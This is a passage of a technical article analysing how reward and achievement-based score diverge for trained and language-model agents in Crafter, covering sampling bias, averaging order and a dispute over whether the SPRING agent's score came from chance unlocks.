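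Dedieu and colleagues later reran both agents in Craftax-Classic, the faster version of the game, and reproduced neither half of the reversal. Their PPO earned 47.4% of the maximum reward and their DreamerV3 47.2%, effectively a tie. PPO's reward was almost the same as in Moon and colleagues' experiment, but its score was only 10.7%, well below DreamerV3's published 14.5%. They give no score for their own DreamerV3 run. Because the reversal disappeared when another group repeated the experiment, it is weak evidence about how the two methods play.

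### Reversals that no single agent displays

Moon and colleagues also list MuZero + SPR, an agent that plans by searching through possible futures. Trained from scratch, it has a return of 8.5 and a score of 4.4%. Hafner's PPO has half that return but a slightly higher score, the widest reversal in the published figures. One could conclude that MuZero + SPR is extremely narrow and reliable.

A return of 8.5 and a score of 4.4% cannot describe the same episodes. An agent with that return unlocks at least 8.5 achievements per episode on average, and the lowest possible score at that average is 5.4%. The agent would get it by unlocking the same eight achievements every time, a ninth half the time, and nothing else. Most likely, the agent learned late and the score includes early failures that the return leaves out.

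The version of MuZero + SPR that first explored the game for 150 million steps without reward gives a more believable contrast. Its return is almost the same as that of Moon and colleagues' own agent (12.7 against 12.6), but its score is lower (16.4% against 21.8%). Moon and colleagues copied the figures for both versions of MuZero + SPR from the paper that introduced them, which used sharper images than the standard game provides, so even this comparison was not made under quite the same conditions.

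Two agents can also rank differently on reward and on score when results are averaged over runs. Dedieu and colleagues' main agent learns partly from real play and partly from play imagined by its world model. It normally waits 200,000 steps before learning from imagined play, because the world model is inaccurate until then. Without this delay, the agent averaged 33.5% of the maximum reward and a score of 12.9%. A simpler agent with no memory or world model had a higher reward, 41.8%, but a lower score, 8.3%.

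The agent without the delay may look broad and erratic because its average combines two very different groups of runs and describes neither. The standard error of its reward is 10.1 percentage points over ten runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 32 points between runs. One would expect a spread that wide if around half the runs collapsed and the other half did about as well as the full agent, which reached 67.4%.

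Dedieu and colleagues mention another divergence between reward and score in a footnote. Curious Replay, a variant of DreamerV3 that chooses more carefully which past experience its world model learns from, has a published score of 19.4%, compared with 14.5% for DreamerV3. They attribute the gain to a few achievements and say that it did not raise the reward. This is to be expected from how the score is calculated, but they list no reward for Curious Replay, so readers cannot check how close the two agents' rewards are.

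### More reward than people, but a lower score

The full agent of Dedieu and colleagues earned 67.42% of the maximum reward after one million steps, a return of about 14.8. Humans earned 65.0%, and Dedieu and colleagues present their agent as the first to exceed that figure. On score, however, the agent ranked below humans, with 27.91% against their 50.5%.

The agent's lead over humans in reward is small. The human figure has a margin of ± 10.5 percentage points, and the people played the original Crafter rather than Craftax-Classic, so it is safer to say that the agent matched them. The gap in score is much larger than this uncertainty.

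Hafner's success rates for human players explain how people can score so high without earning more reward. All 22 rates are above zero, and the lowest are 8% for eating a ripe plant and 12% for collecting a diamond. People often skip easy achievements such as placing a plant, which they do in 24% of games. Each skipped achievement lowers the reward for that game by a full point, but a 24% success rate still adds a good deal to the score.

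If the experts had never made either iron tool, collected a diamond or eaten a ripe plant, but had otherwise played the same, they would have lost 0.68 unlocks per game, about 5% of their total. Their score, calculated from all 100 games together, would have fallen from about 52% to about 31%, close to the agent's 27.9%. (Hafner's 50.5% is slightly lower than 52% because he split the games into five groups and averaged their scores.) These four rare achievements can therefore account for most of a gap this size.

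It is less certain that they account for this gap. Dedieu and colleagues report results "after 1M environment interactions" but do not specify which episodes the score covers. If the agent's episodes end in death, a return of 14.8 means an average of about 15.7 unlocks. The lowest possible score at that average is 27.3%, and the reported score is barely higher. For both numbers to describe the finished agent, it would have to unlock almost every achievement either always or never, which is implausible in a game with random maps and monsters. The score probably includes episodes from earlier in training, as Hafner's protocol requires.

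That would make the comparison unfair to the agent, because the human experts had already practised and their score includes no early failures. It would be fairer to compare the experts with agents that have finished training.

### Ten million steps

*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* makes that comparison possible. It introduces EMERALD, an agent whose world model keeps track of where things are in the image and therefore misses fewer small details, such as diamonds and arrows. The paper lists success rates after ten million steps, ten times Hafner's budget, for EMERALD and three other world-model agents (two sizes of DreamerV3 and Δ-IRIS). EMERALD's rates come from 256 evaluation episodes played after training. For all four agents, the return equals the sum of the success rates minus 0.9, to within rounding, so both measures describe the finished agents.

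| | Return | Score (%) | Place plant | Place furnace | Iron pickaxe | Iron sword | Eat plant | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 14.3 | 50.5 | 24.0 | 32.0 | 26.0 | 22.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| DreamerV3, medium | 14.0 | 34.9 | 86.3 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| DreamerV3, extra large | 15.4 | 39.6 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Δ-IRIS | 16.1 | 42.5 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
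| EMERALD | 16.8 | 58.1 | 99.9 | 96.2 | 41.5 | 41.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The four trained agents rank in the same order on return and on score. The human experts move relative to them, from fourth of five on return to second on score. The extra-large DreamerV3 and Δ-IRIS both get a higher return than the experts but a lower score, so the split that Dedieu and colleagues found does not depend on counting early episodes.

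These two agents complete roughly the first two-thirds of the list in nearly every episode but almost never get beyond collecting iron. People complete more of the hard tasks but are less consistent, sometimes skipping easy ones that the agents reliably do.

EMERALD passes the human experts on score as well as return, and the paper presents it as the first method to do so within ten million steps. Nearly all of its lead over Δ-IRIS in score comes from iron tools. Δ-IRIS collects iron in 76.6% of episodes but almost never makes tools from it. If it made the iron pickaxe and sword as often as EMERALD does, and changed nothing else, its score would rise from 42.5% to 57.6%, but its return would rise by only 0.8. Two simplified versions of EMERALD have the same return as Δ-IRIS, 16.1, but score 51.6% and 53.8%.

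The success rates for the rarest achievements depend on very few episodes. Every success rate listed for Δ-IRIS is a multiple of 1/64, so its 1.6% for the iron sword probably means it made the sword in only one of 64 episodes. Without that sword, its score would be almost two points lower.

An agent can also exceed the human score without matching people on the hardest achievements. EMERALD finds a diamond in 0.5% of episodes and eats a ripe plant in 0.1%, compared with 12% and 8% for people. It makes up for this with iron tools and all the routine achievements that people skip. People unlocked all 22 achievements in five of the 100 human games, but EMERALD can do so in at most 0.1% of episodes because it so rarely eats a ripe plant.

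Trained agents have therefore reached the human score, provided that they get ten million steps. Within Hafner's original budget, Dedieu and colleagues report 27.9%, a little over half the human score. The human figures depend on who plays and what they try to do. *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) reports results for 18 people who were trained and had to pass a test first. They succeeded at 85% of Crafter tasks, averaged over three levels of difficulty, against 72% for the best agent in the study and 70% for DreamerV3. These success rates are neither Hafner's score nor a return, so they cannot be added to his scoreboard. But people given a specific task may well do better on it than Hafner's experts, who had the whole game to play and often did not plant saplings.

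## How much of the disagreement comes from how the runs are sampled and averaged?

When a score is computed from only a few episodes, sampling alone can account for a large part of the disagreement. Hafner's human experts score about 52% when all 100 of their games are pooled, but five of their games would typically give a score of about 40%, even though the expected number of unlocks per game is the same. Reward and score can also diverge because they cover different stretches of training, or because researchers average the episodes in a different order.

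### Beginners and finished players

Hafner computes the score over all one million training steps but the return over only the last 100,000. An achievement that the agent learns late therefore counts fully towards the return but only partly towards the score.

Suppose an agent trains on episodes of equal length and makes an iron pickaxe in 40% of the last tenth of them, but in none of the earlier ones. The pickaxe adds 0.4 to the average return at the end of training. The score uses the success rate over all of training, which is only 4%, so the pickaxe adds ln(1 + 4) = 1.61 to the sum of logarithms behind the score. If the score used only the last tenth of episodes, the pickaxe would add ln(1 + 40) = 3.71.

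The score also tends to give early training more weight than its share of the steps. Hafner fixes the number of steps rather than episodes, and an agent that dies quickly early in training plays more episodes in that period. If an agent's episodes last 200 steps in the first half of a million-step run and 1,000 steps in the second, it plays 2,500 episodes in the first half and 500 in the second. Five-sixths of the episodes used to compute its score then come from the half in which it played worse.

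Hafner's figures show roughly how much the averaging period matters. DreamerV2 averages 7.84 unlocks per episode over all of training, but its return of 9.0 at the end implies between 9.0 and 9.9 unlocks. RND drops from an average of 1.90 unlocks over training to at most 1.6 at the end. These comparisons are approximate because Hafner's returns and success rates don't match exactly.

RND's decline illustrates why Hafner chose the long window, since a window at the end of the run would miss much of what a novelty-seeking agent had explored. Agents that learn from the reward score higher over the long window if they learn quickly. Hafner limits the number of steps because results from longer runs would mainly reflect computing power.

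Neither reason applies to people or language models that are no longer learning during the test. Their scores describe finished play, as do those of some trained agents:

| Player | Play that the score covers | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Hafner's trained agents | all of training, up to one million steps | varies by agent |
| Hafner's human experts | after several hours of practice | 100 |
| EMERALD | after ten million steps of training | 256 |
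| C-VPT (Park and colleagues) | after training on recorded expert play | 100 |
| Language models (Li and colleagues) | no learning during the test, at most 160 actions | 1,600 |

Park and colleagues trained C-VPT to imitate two expert agents, each of which had practised for 10 billion steps. The larger version scores 97.7%. They list it beside DreamerV3's published 14.5%, but DreamerV3 had a million steps to learn the game, and its score includes its early failures. The difference in score therefore reflects the expert agents' practice and which episodes are counted, as well as the quality of the two methods. Comparing C-VPT with the human experts' 50.5% is fairer in this respect, because both had finished learning.

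Two scores can also be close when they measure quite different things. In the tests by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6-terra scores 5.10 without a separate planner, slightly more than the 4.6 of Hafner's PPO agent. The language model's average includes no early training failures, which raises its score, but the model must stop after 160 actions, which lowers it. PPO's episodes can last up to 10,000 steps, and with these differences the two scores don't show which agent plays Crafter better.

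The window cannot explain every gap. Even when return and score are both measured on finished agents, the extra-large DreamerV3 and Δ-IRIS have higher returns than the human experts but lower scores.

### Five episodes are too few

Language models are slow and expensive to run for thousands of steps, so researchers often test them on only a few episodes. With five episodes, a success rate can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, so an achievement that an agent unlocks in 5% of its episodes will always appear much rarer or much more common than it is.

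The table shows possible results for such an achievement in a test of five episodes. The log term, ln(1 + success rate), is the amount the achievement adds to the sum of 22 logarithms.

| Episodes with the unlock | Probability | Estimated success rate | Log term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.4% | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 20.4% | 20% | 3.04 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 40% | 3.71 |
| 3 or more | 0.1% | at least 60% | at least 4.11 |

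Averaged over many such tests, the estimated success rate is exactly 5%, so the achievement contributes the right amount to the mean return. But the log term averages only about 0.70, compared with its true value of ln 6 = 1.79. About three tests in four record no success and understate the log term by the full 1.79, while the rest overstate it by 1.25 or more.

This downward bias occurs because the logarithm rises steeply near zero and then flattens, so overestimating a rate adds less than underestimating it by the same amount takes away. The bias is largest for rare achievements and shrinks as the number of episodes grows:

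| True success rate | True log term | Average with 5 episodes | With 10 | With 20 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| 5% | 1.79 | 0.70 | 1.02 | 1.34 | 1.72 |
| 50% | 3.93 | 3.75 | 3.87 | 3.91 | 3.93 |

An agent tested on five episodes will tend to score lower than an identical agent tested on 100. Averaging the scores from more five-episode tests would not correct this, because each score would have the same bias.

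The bias also affects some agents more than others. The steady agent from the earlier example unlocks the same 13 achievements every time, so it scores 14.3 however few episodes it plays. The varied agent unlocks each of five achievements in only 20% of episodes. Its true score is 23.8, but tests of five episodes would give it about 20 on average. Small tests therefore understate the advantage of breadth, which the score is meant to measure.

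The score from a single small test can still be far too high. If an agent with a score of 10 unlocks one new achievement in one of five episodes, its score rises to 11.6 and its mean return rises by 0.2. If it instead collects iron, makes an iron pickaxe and mines a diamond for the first time, all in one exceptional episode of the five, its score rises to 15.7 and its mean return rises by 0.6. These increases in return exclude any change in health.

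The mean return has no such bias, but it is still uncertain after five episodes because a few favourable maps can raise it too. Neither measure shows how often an agent would unlock an achievement with more episodes if it missed it in the test. If an agent finds no diamond in five episodes, its true success rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 episodes without one, the limit is about 3%.

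Agents trained under Hafner's protocol usually play enough episodes to avoid the worst of this. But the longer an agent survives, the fewer episodes fit into a million steps. Park and colleagues' recorded expert games average 7,887 steps, so an agent that survived that long from the start would play only about 127 episodes.

### Averaging before or after the logarithm

Researchers can pool all episodes, calculate 22 success rates and compute one score, or they can compute a score for each group of episodes and average those scores. The two methods give the same mean return if the groups are equally large. Pooling gives a score at least as high as averaging the groups, and higher if the groups differ in what they unlock.

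In *ENGRAM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce a method for training a language model on its stored experience. They calculate the share of test worlds in which the agent reaches each achievement, then compute the aggregate from those shares. When defining their measures, they warn that averaging a separate score for each world "yields a different quantity".

The difference is greatest when each group is a single episode. Every success rate in one episode is either 0% or 100%, so an episode with $k$ unlocks has the score

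$$101^{k/22} - 1$$

A score computed from a single episode depends only on how many achievements the agent unlocked, not on which ones. Averaging these scores therefore ignores whether the agent unlocks different achievements in different episodes. Under this averaging, the score of an agent whose unlocks vary between episodes drops from 23.8 to 14.6 if its occasional unlocks occur independently, while an agent that unlocks the same achievements every time stays at 14.3. The varied agent loses nearly all of its lead, although neither agent has changed how it plays.

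Hafner's method lies between these extremes. He pools the episodes within each training run, computes a score for each run, and averages the ten scores. The success rates in his tables are averages over all runs, so readers cannot always recover the published score from them. DreamerV2's listed rates give 10.8, but its published score is 10.0. PPO's rates give 4.6, the same as its published score.

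Averaging over training runs makes sense for trained agents, because someone who trains an agent once gets one run. It also lets researchers report how much the runs differ. Hafner had no training runs for the human experts, so he treated five random groups of 20 games as runs. The experts' published score is below the pooled 52% partly because the small-sample bias lowers scores noticeably in groups of only 20 games.

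The word "seed" can cause mistakes because it has more than one meaning. Hafner's ten seeds are ten training runs, each with many episodes, but in tests of language models a seed often means a single map. Someone testing a language model who followed Hafner's instruction to compute the score for each seed and then average might be averaging single-episode scores, which Yang and colleagues warn against.

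### How recent work handles uncertainty

Yang and colleagues estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, using the tested worlds as a stand-in for all the worlds the agent might meet. They repeatedly draw a set of worlds at random from the test, allowing repeats, recompute the measure for each set, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They keep all 22 achievements from each world together, because drawing achievements separately would break the links between them. For example, an episode with a diamond must also contain an iron pickaxe. When they compare methods, they use the same resampled worlds for each, so that no method benefits from easier maps.

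Resampling can't make up for having very few test episodes. If an agent never found a diamond, its diamond rate is zero in every resample, even if it was capable of finding one. If it found one in a single episode out of five, about a third of the resamples leave that episode out. The resampled scores also have the same downward bias as the original score, so the interval tends to be too low.

Resampling worlds also doesn't measure how much the result would change if the researchers trained the agent again. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this for comparisons based on a single training seed. Li and colleagues play each of 200 maps eight times, which raises a related problem. Iron close to the starting point helps in all eight plays of a map, so their 1,600 episodes contain less information than episodes on 1,600 different maps would. An analysis of such data should resample maps rather than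 individual plays.

Yang and colleagues define both the score and the arithmetic measure, which they call progress, but they report only progress in their Crafter results. With the language model Qwen3-8B, their method reaches 34.2% and an earlier method called MAGE reaches 33.5%. With Llama-3.1-8B, MAGE is ahead, 28.1% to 27.4%. Both differences are smaller than the reported uncertainties, so neither is good evidence that one method plays Crafter better.

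Peak progress, the highest progress an agent reaches in any of several training rounds, is biased upward because each round's result is noisy. If an agent's true progress stayed the same over five rounds, and each measurement had a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, its peak would on average be about 2.7 points too high.

*Optimistic Policy Regularization* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2026) gives a clearer account of a small difference in score. Its method adds a reward to PPO for actions that were common in the agent's best episodes. The researchers fixed all the settings before testing it in Crafter, then trained PPO with and without the added reward for one million steps, using ten paired seeds. PPO scored 4.87 with the reward and 4.78 without it. The difference of 0.10 has a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.33, and the method scored higher in six of the ten pairs. The paper concludes that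 the result supports the method's transfer to Crafter but leaves the difference in score unresolved. The interval supports only the second conclusion, because it includes both a small loss and a small gain.

Fixing the settings beforehand prevents researchers from tuning a method to the test. They should also name a primary endpoint, the measure they will use to decide the comparison. Otherwise they can look at both reward and score and emphasise whichever favours their method. If each measure has a 5% chance of showing a false difference, the chance that at least one will can be almost 10%. Researchers can still report the other measure alongside the primary endpoint.

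*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on six games. For Crafter, it averages the share of the 22 achievements that a model reaches in each episode, without taking a logarithm. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues chose this measure to put all six games on a common scale from 0 to 100, not because of the score's small-sample bias. But it suits their test well because they use only ten seeds for Crafter. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, which republishes the results, models play each environment or task between 5 and 25 times.

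The plain share is unbiased even with ten episodes, and its standard error is easy to calculate. In the text-only test, GPT-4o reached 33.1% with a standard error of 2.3 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 32.7% with one of 3.2, so these 2024 results don't establish which model was better. The plain share gives no extra credit for rare achievements, which is Hafner's objection, but ten episodes are too few to measure how often a model finds a diamond anyway.

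### What to report

For tests with fewer than about 100 episodes, the plain share or mean return is a safer primary measure than the score. For larger tests, the choice can depend on whether typical performance or breadth matters more. Either way, readers need the following information to judge a gap between reward and score.

| What to report | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| All 22 success rates | Mistaking a gain on one or two rare achievements for a general improvement |
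| Number of episodes, maps and training runs | Comparing scores with different small-sample biases, or counting repeated plays of one map as independent |
| Window and step limit | Comparing an agent that is still learning with a finished one, or a short game with a long one |
| Order of averaging | Treating an average of separate scores as if it were a score from pooled success rates |
| 95% intervals for both measures, with the unit that was resampled | Treating a lucky map or training run as a real difference |
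| Chance baseline under the same step limit | Crediting an agent with skill for unlocks that random actions also produce, such as waking up |
| Score and mean return from the same episodes, with the primary measure named in advance | Mistaking a difference in windows for a difference in play, or choosing the more flattering measure afterwards |

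## Did a language-model agent raise its score through chance unlocks?

The published evidence does not show that SPRING, an agent that plays Crafter using OpenAI's language model GPT-4, raised its score through chance unlocks. Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues introduced the agent in *SPRING* (2023). Wu, Fan and colleagues then presented another agent in *AgentKit* (2024), with a slightly higher return but a much lower score. They attributed SPRING's higher score to minor achievements that it unlocked at random. A couple of rare unlocks could produce a gap of that size, but the main example they give, eating a ripe plant, takes so many steps in the right order that it is unlikely to happen by accident.

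### How the two agents play

In SPRING, a language model reads Hafner's paper on Crafter one paragraph at a time, picks out the paragraphs that would help a player, and condenses them into notes on the game's objectives, objects and actions. GPT-4 then plays from these notes without any training in the game.

At every step, a separate program describes the screen in text, listing the nearest object of each kind, the player's inventory, and the levels of health, food, water and energy. GPT-4 then answers nine questions, including what is nearby, whether the last action worked, and what the three most important sub-tasks and the five best actions are. The prompt for each question contains the notes, the last two observations, and GPT-4's answers to any earlier questions it depends on. SPRING takes the action named in the final answer or, if it finds no valid action there, interacts with whatever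 the player is facing.

AgentKit is a toolkit for building agents from many small prompts, each covering one part of a decision. Its Crafter agent plays from the notes that SPRING extracted, but it also plans, reflects on its mistakes and remembers what it learns. It reviews its last 25 steps, picks the most pressing challenge, and sets three subgoals, each with a completion criterion. It also keeps a knowledge base of facts missing from the notes. In one example, the notes don't state how much wood a table needs, so the agent tries to place one with a single piece of wood and fails. It collects more, tries again, and records the amount.

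AgentKit's agent also receives a list of the achievements it has not yet unlocked. It is prompted to consider whether each possible action would unlock a new one, and to pursue the remaining achievements in order of difficulty when it is safe. Wu and colleagues describe no such list for SPRING. This makes SPRING's higher score more surprising, because AgentKit's agent, the newer of the two, had more direct guidance towards the unlocks that both measures count.

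### The results

OpenAI has released several generations of models since, so both agents are now of historical interest. The table includes a rerun of SPRING with a cheaper model, which the AgentKit paper reports for comparison.

| Agent | Language model | Trials | Score (%) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPRING | GPT-4 | 5 | 27.3 ± 1.2 | 12.3 ± 0.7 |
| AgentKit's agent | GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo | 3 | 20.64 | 12.8 ± 2.1 |
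| SPRING, rerun | GPT-4-turbo | 3 | 7.74 | 7.1 ± 3.4 |

Wu and colleagues compared SPRING with DreamerV3, which was then the best trained agent and had a score of 14.5% and a return of 11.7. SPRING's score was 88% higher, but its return was only 5% higher. Part of the difference in score arises because DreamerV3's score includes its early failures in training. SPRING also made stone tools and collected iron, which are among the harder achievements, more than ten times as often as the trained agents.

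SPRING's score is 6.7 points higher than that of AgentKit's agent, but its return is 0.5 lower. If the margins of error are standard deviations, the difference in return is less than half its standard error, so the two agents may well have equal returns. The difference in score is harder to judge because AgentKit's figure comes from one group of three trials and has no margin of error.

SPRING's score also benefits from a larger number of trials, because small tests tend to lower the score. The varied agent from the earlier example, whose return is close to those of SPRING and AgentKit's agent, would score about 20 on average in tests of five games and about 18 in tests of three. An effect of that size would explain roughly two of the 6.7 points.

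This assumes that each trial is a single game, which the SPRING paper does not specify. The 27.3% cannot be an average of single-game scores, because a game with 13 unlocks scores only 14.3%. The researchers must have pooled several games before taking logarithms, so unlocks in only one or two games could have raised the score considerably.

### Can an unlock raise the score but not the reward?

Wu and colleagues write in *AgentKit* that SPRING tends to "randomly unlock less important achievements", such as eating a plant and collecting a sapling. They say this improves the score but does not affect the reward.

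Taken literally, the second part is false, because a lucky sapling adds as much reward as a carefully planned iron pickaxe.

The statement makes more sense as a claim about size. If SPRING unlocked an achievement in one of five games, that would add 0.2 to its average return, which is easy to miss when the return varies by 0.7 between trials. It would also raise the achievement's success rate from 0% to 20%, which multiplies $1+S$ by the 22nd root of 21, or 1.148.

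Removing one such unlock would lower SPRING's score from 27.3% to 23.6%. Removing two would lower it to about 20.5%, almost exactly the score of AgentKit's agent. SPRING's return would fall only from 12.3 to 11.9. Two lucky unlocks could therefore account for the whole gap in score between the two agents. This is only an illustration, because it assumes that SPRING played five games and unlocked each of the two achievements once.

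The argument works much less well for achievements that SPRING unlocked often:

| Games with the unlock, out of 5 | Contribution to return | SPRING's score without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 23.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 22.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 21.9 |

The first success adds 3.7 points to the score, and the next four together add only 1.7. An achievement that SPRING unlocked in every game would add one point to its return, which is twice the difference between the two agents' returns.

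Collecting a sapling may well be such an achievement, since even Hafner's random agent does it in half of its episodes. Saplings and ripe plants are also not independent examples, because the player must collect and place a sapling before eating a plant. A game in which SPRING ate a plant therefore contains at least three related unlocks. If all three happened in only one of the five games, removing them would lower the score to 17.7% and the return to 11.7.

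A lucky unlock could also make SPRING miss another achievement. For example, it might spend so long looking after a plant that it missed an achievement it unlocked in every other game. Its average return would not change, but $1+S$ would still rise by about 14%. Wu and colleagues do not report this happening, so it is only a possible explanation of their result.

SPRING's published success rates are compatible with the illustration but do not confirm it. Wu and colleagues report that SPRING ate plants more than ten times as often as the trained agents, but the trained agents hardly ever did so. DreamerV2, for instance, ate a plant in 0.1% of episodes. A single success in five games would give SPRING a rate 200 times higher, so the comparison does not show whether SPRING eats plants regularly or did so only once.

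### Luck or prior knowledge?

The SPRING paper attributes the plant-eating to prior knowledge. The notes, which Wu and colleagues reprint in *AgentKit*, support this because they recommend collecting saplings, defending them against monsters, and eating the fruit for a steady supply of food. An agent that follows these instructions is doing what it was told, even if it seldom succeeds.

Eating a plant is also hard to do by accident because the fruit takes a long time to ripen. SPRING's games typically lasted around 300 steps and at most about 500, so the agent would have had to plant the sapling early. Hafner's random agent places a plant in 44.6% of its episodes, but its success rate for eating one rounds to zero.

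Human experts eat a ripe plant in only 8% of games. An agent with the same success rate would eat at least one in about a third of five-game tests, so a single success would not be surprising from a player who knows how to eat one. It also would not show that SPRING eats plants more reliably than people.

SPRING could easily collect a sapling by accident, because it interacts with whatever is in front of it when GPT-4 fails to name a valid action, and interacting with grass sometimes yields a sapling. GPT-4 could then see the sapling in the inventory and decide to plant it, so only the first unlock would be due to luck.

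An experiment in the SPRING paper suggests that chance unlocks were too rare to explain much of SPRING's play. Without the notes, SPRING's return fell from 12.3 to 0.5, so it unlocked at most 1.4 achievements per game, fewer than an agent that acts at random. With only the part of the notes that describes the actions and their requirements, its return was 8.2. SPRING therefore owed most of its unlocks to what it had read. The paper gives only average returns and the furthest achievement reached for these versions, so the experiment does not show whether removing the notes also stopped SPRING from eating plants.

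Another reason to doubt the random-unlock explanation is that SPRING never placed a stone. Any player carrying a stone can place it in one step, and DreamerV2 placed one in 29% of its episodes. If SPRING often unlocked minor achievements by accident, it would probably have unlocked this one.

Wu and colleagues explain the omission by saying that Hafner's paper did not present placing stones as beneficial. This is doubtful, because the notes reprinted in *AgentKit* list placing stones as a desired interaction and suggest using them to block arrows. If SPRING had the same notes, it did not follow all of their advice. Placing a stone in every game would have added a point to its return and raised its score from 27.3% to 33.9%, a gain about as large as its lead over AgentKit's agent.

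SPRING's high score may also come partly from iron tools. Wu and colleagues measure depth as the number of stages an agent completes in the game's chain of achievements. Collecting iron is at depth 5, and SPRING reached depth 6, so it apparently made an iron tool at least once. Making one in one of five games would raise the score as much as eating one plant. But an iron tool takes so many earlier steps that it would be odd to call it a random unlock.

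### What AgentKit's evidence can support

The AgentKit paper presents the random unlocks as something its researchers observed. Readers cannot check this, because the paper gives no success rates by achievement for either agent and describes no game in which SPRING unlocked something by chance. The observation still deserves some weight, since Yue Wu is the first author of both papers and may have seen records of the original games.

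It is also unclear which version of SPRING the researchers observed. If they saw random unlocks in their rerun with GPT-4-turbo, those unlocks cannot explain the original score of 27.3%, because the rerun scored only 7.74%.

Wu and colleagues also describe AgentKit's agent as more consistent than SPRING and take its lower score as a sign of this. A more consistent agent can have a lower score for the same return, but AgentKit's agent was more consistent only in comparison with the SPRING rerun. Its return varied three times as much between trials as that of the original SPRING (± 2.1 against ± 0.7).

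Chance may also have helped SPRING if variation in GPT-4's answers led it to try something else when a plan failed. Wu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-turbo follows instructions more faithfully than GPT-4 and so gets stuck when the notes are wrong, whereas their own agent does not need randomness to get past unexpected situations. They also found GPT-4-turbo worse at spatial reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomness. But if randomness did help in this way, it would have raised the return as well as the score, and both fell sharply in the rerun.

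### What a larger test would settle

Running both agents for 100 games each would show whether the gap in score is real, which achievements produce it, and whether AgentKit's agent has a higher return. If SPRING ate a plant in one of five games, its true success rate could be from 0.5% to 72% at 95% confidence. Twenty successes in 100 games would narrow that range to 13–29%.

Both agents would have to use the same language model and the same maps. Otherwise the test could not separate the effect of AgentKit's planning and memory from differences between the models or maps. Even with these controls, the test would not show whether SPRING unlocked an achievement by plan or by chance. Researchers would need to read SPRING's answers, which include its three main sub-tasks at every step.

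Wu and colleagues estimated that a game of SPRING with GPT-4 cost up to $270, so 100 games could cost up to $27,000. This expense helps explain why researchers drew conclusions from three or five trials.

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Agent Learning through World Dynamics Modeling*, reran SPRING's official code with GPT-4o and five random seeds. SPRING reached a score of 8.2% and a return of 6.9, close to the results of the GPT-4-turbo rerun. Two groups have therefore failed to reproduce SPRING's original performance with other models. The original result may have depended on the particular version of GPT-4, on lucky games, or both.

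### Later agents with the same pattern

Sun and colleagues ran SPRING as a comparison for their own agent, DiVE, which also uses GPT-4o. DiVE learns the rules of the game from ten human demonstrations instead of a paper. One component proposes rules, and another, the Verifier, discards those that do not hold in the demonstrations. A third, the Evolver, works out strategies for the current situation.

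DiVE had a return of 14.5 and a score of 35.9%, while Hafner's human experts had a return of 14.3 and a score of 50.5%. Like some trained agents, it matched people on return but not on score. If each of its five seeds was a single game, much of the gap in score may come from the small number of games, since the human experts would typically score only about 40% over five games.

A clearer reversal appears among simplified versions of DiVE. Two in the table use rules from SPRING's notes instead of rules learned from demonstrations.

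| Version of DiVE | Score (%) | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rules, no Verifier | 9.8 ± 1.0 | 10.1 ± 0.7 |
| Learned rules, no Verifier or Evolver | 11.5 ± 4.9 | 8.3 ± 3.8 |
| Rules from SPRING's notes, no Evolver | 12.1 ± 4.6 | 8.7 ± 3.0 |
| Rules from SPRING's notes, with Evolver | 15.7 ± 5.3 | 8.9 ± 5.1 |

The version in the first row has the highest return but the lowest score. Its return also varies much less between runs than those of the other three. A low score is expected from such a consistent agent, since the score is higher for agents that unlock different things in different games. The consistency may be because, without the Verifier, the agent keeps following the same false rules and gets stuck at the same point each time.

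The pattern does not depend on any particular lucky unlock, but it is weak evidence because the differences in return are small compared with the variation between runs. The order could change in a larger test.

Tests of more recent models have not resolved the dispute over SPRING. Li and colleagues tested language models from 2026 in Crafter, but they stopped each episode after 160 actions, too soon for a sapling to ripen. An agent could still pick up a sapling by chance and raise its score, but it could not eat the plant.

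## How can an incidental unlock be told from a skill?

A single unlock rarely shows whether an agent was skilled or lucky. Researchers can learn more by comparing the agent with random play, testing whether it repeats the unlock on new maps, and checking what it does next. In Crafter, collecting a sapling is weak evidence of skill because random agents often do it too. Eating ripe plants regularly is strong evidence because the agent has to plant a sapling early, then keep itself and the plant alive.

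### Four ways to unlock an achievement

An agent can unlock an achievement:

- by a chance action, as when an agent that acts at random goes to sleep and later wakes up
- as a by-product of another goal, as when a player tunnelling towards iron mines some coal that is in the way
- by seeking novelty, as when Hafner's RND agent drank from lakes in about half of its episodes although it never saw the reward
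- by deliberate and repeatable pursuit, as when a player gathers wood, coal and iron and returns to its table and furnace to make an iron pickaxe

An incidental unlock is one that the agent was neither pursuing nor able to repeat reliably. An agent that tunnels through mountains in every episode will nearly always collect coal, even if it has no use for it, so that by-product is not incidental. Novelty-seeking is a borderline case, because the agent pursues new experiences rather than the achievement itself and may stop once they become familiar. One episode can also include both incidental and deliberate unlocks, for example if an agent picks up a sapling by accident and then plants it on purpose.

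Crafter's rules make two achievements especially easy to unlock by chance. The player can sleep anywhere, without tools or materials, whenever its energy is below the maximum, and energy runs down by itself. An agent that picks uniformly at random among the 17 actions has a 95% chance of choosing sleep at least once in any 50 steps, and then only has to survive until it wakes.

Jian, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note in *Thinking with Patterns* that the player always starts on grass and can keep harvesting it in one spot until a sapling drops. Planting the sapling takes one more action. A wood pickaxe is much harder to make by accident because it takes several steps in the right order.

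### What each test can show

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
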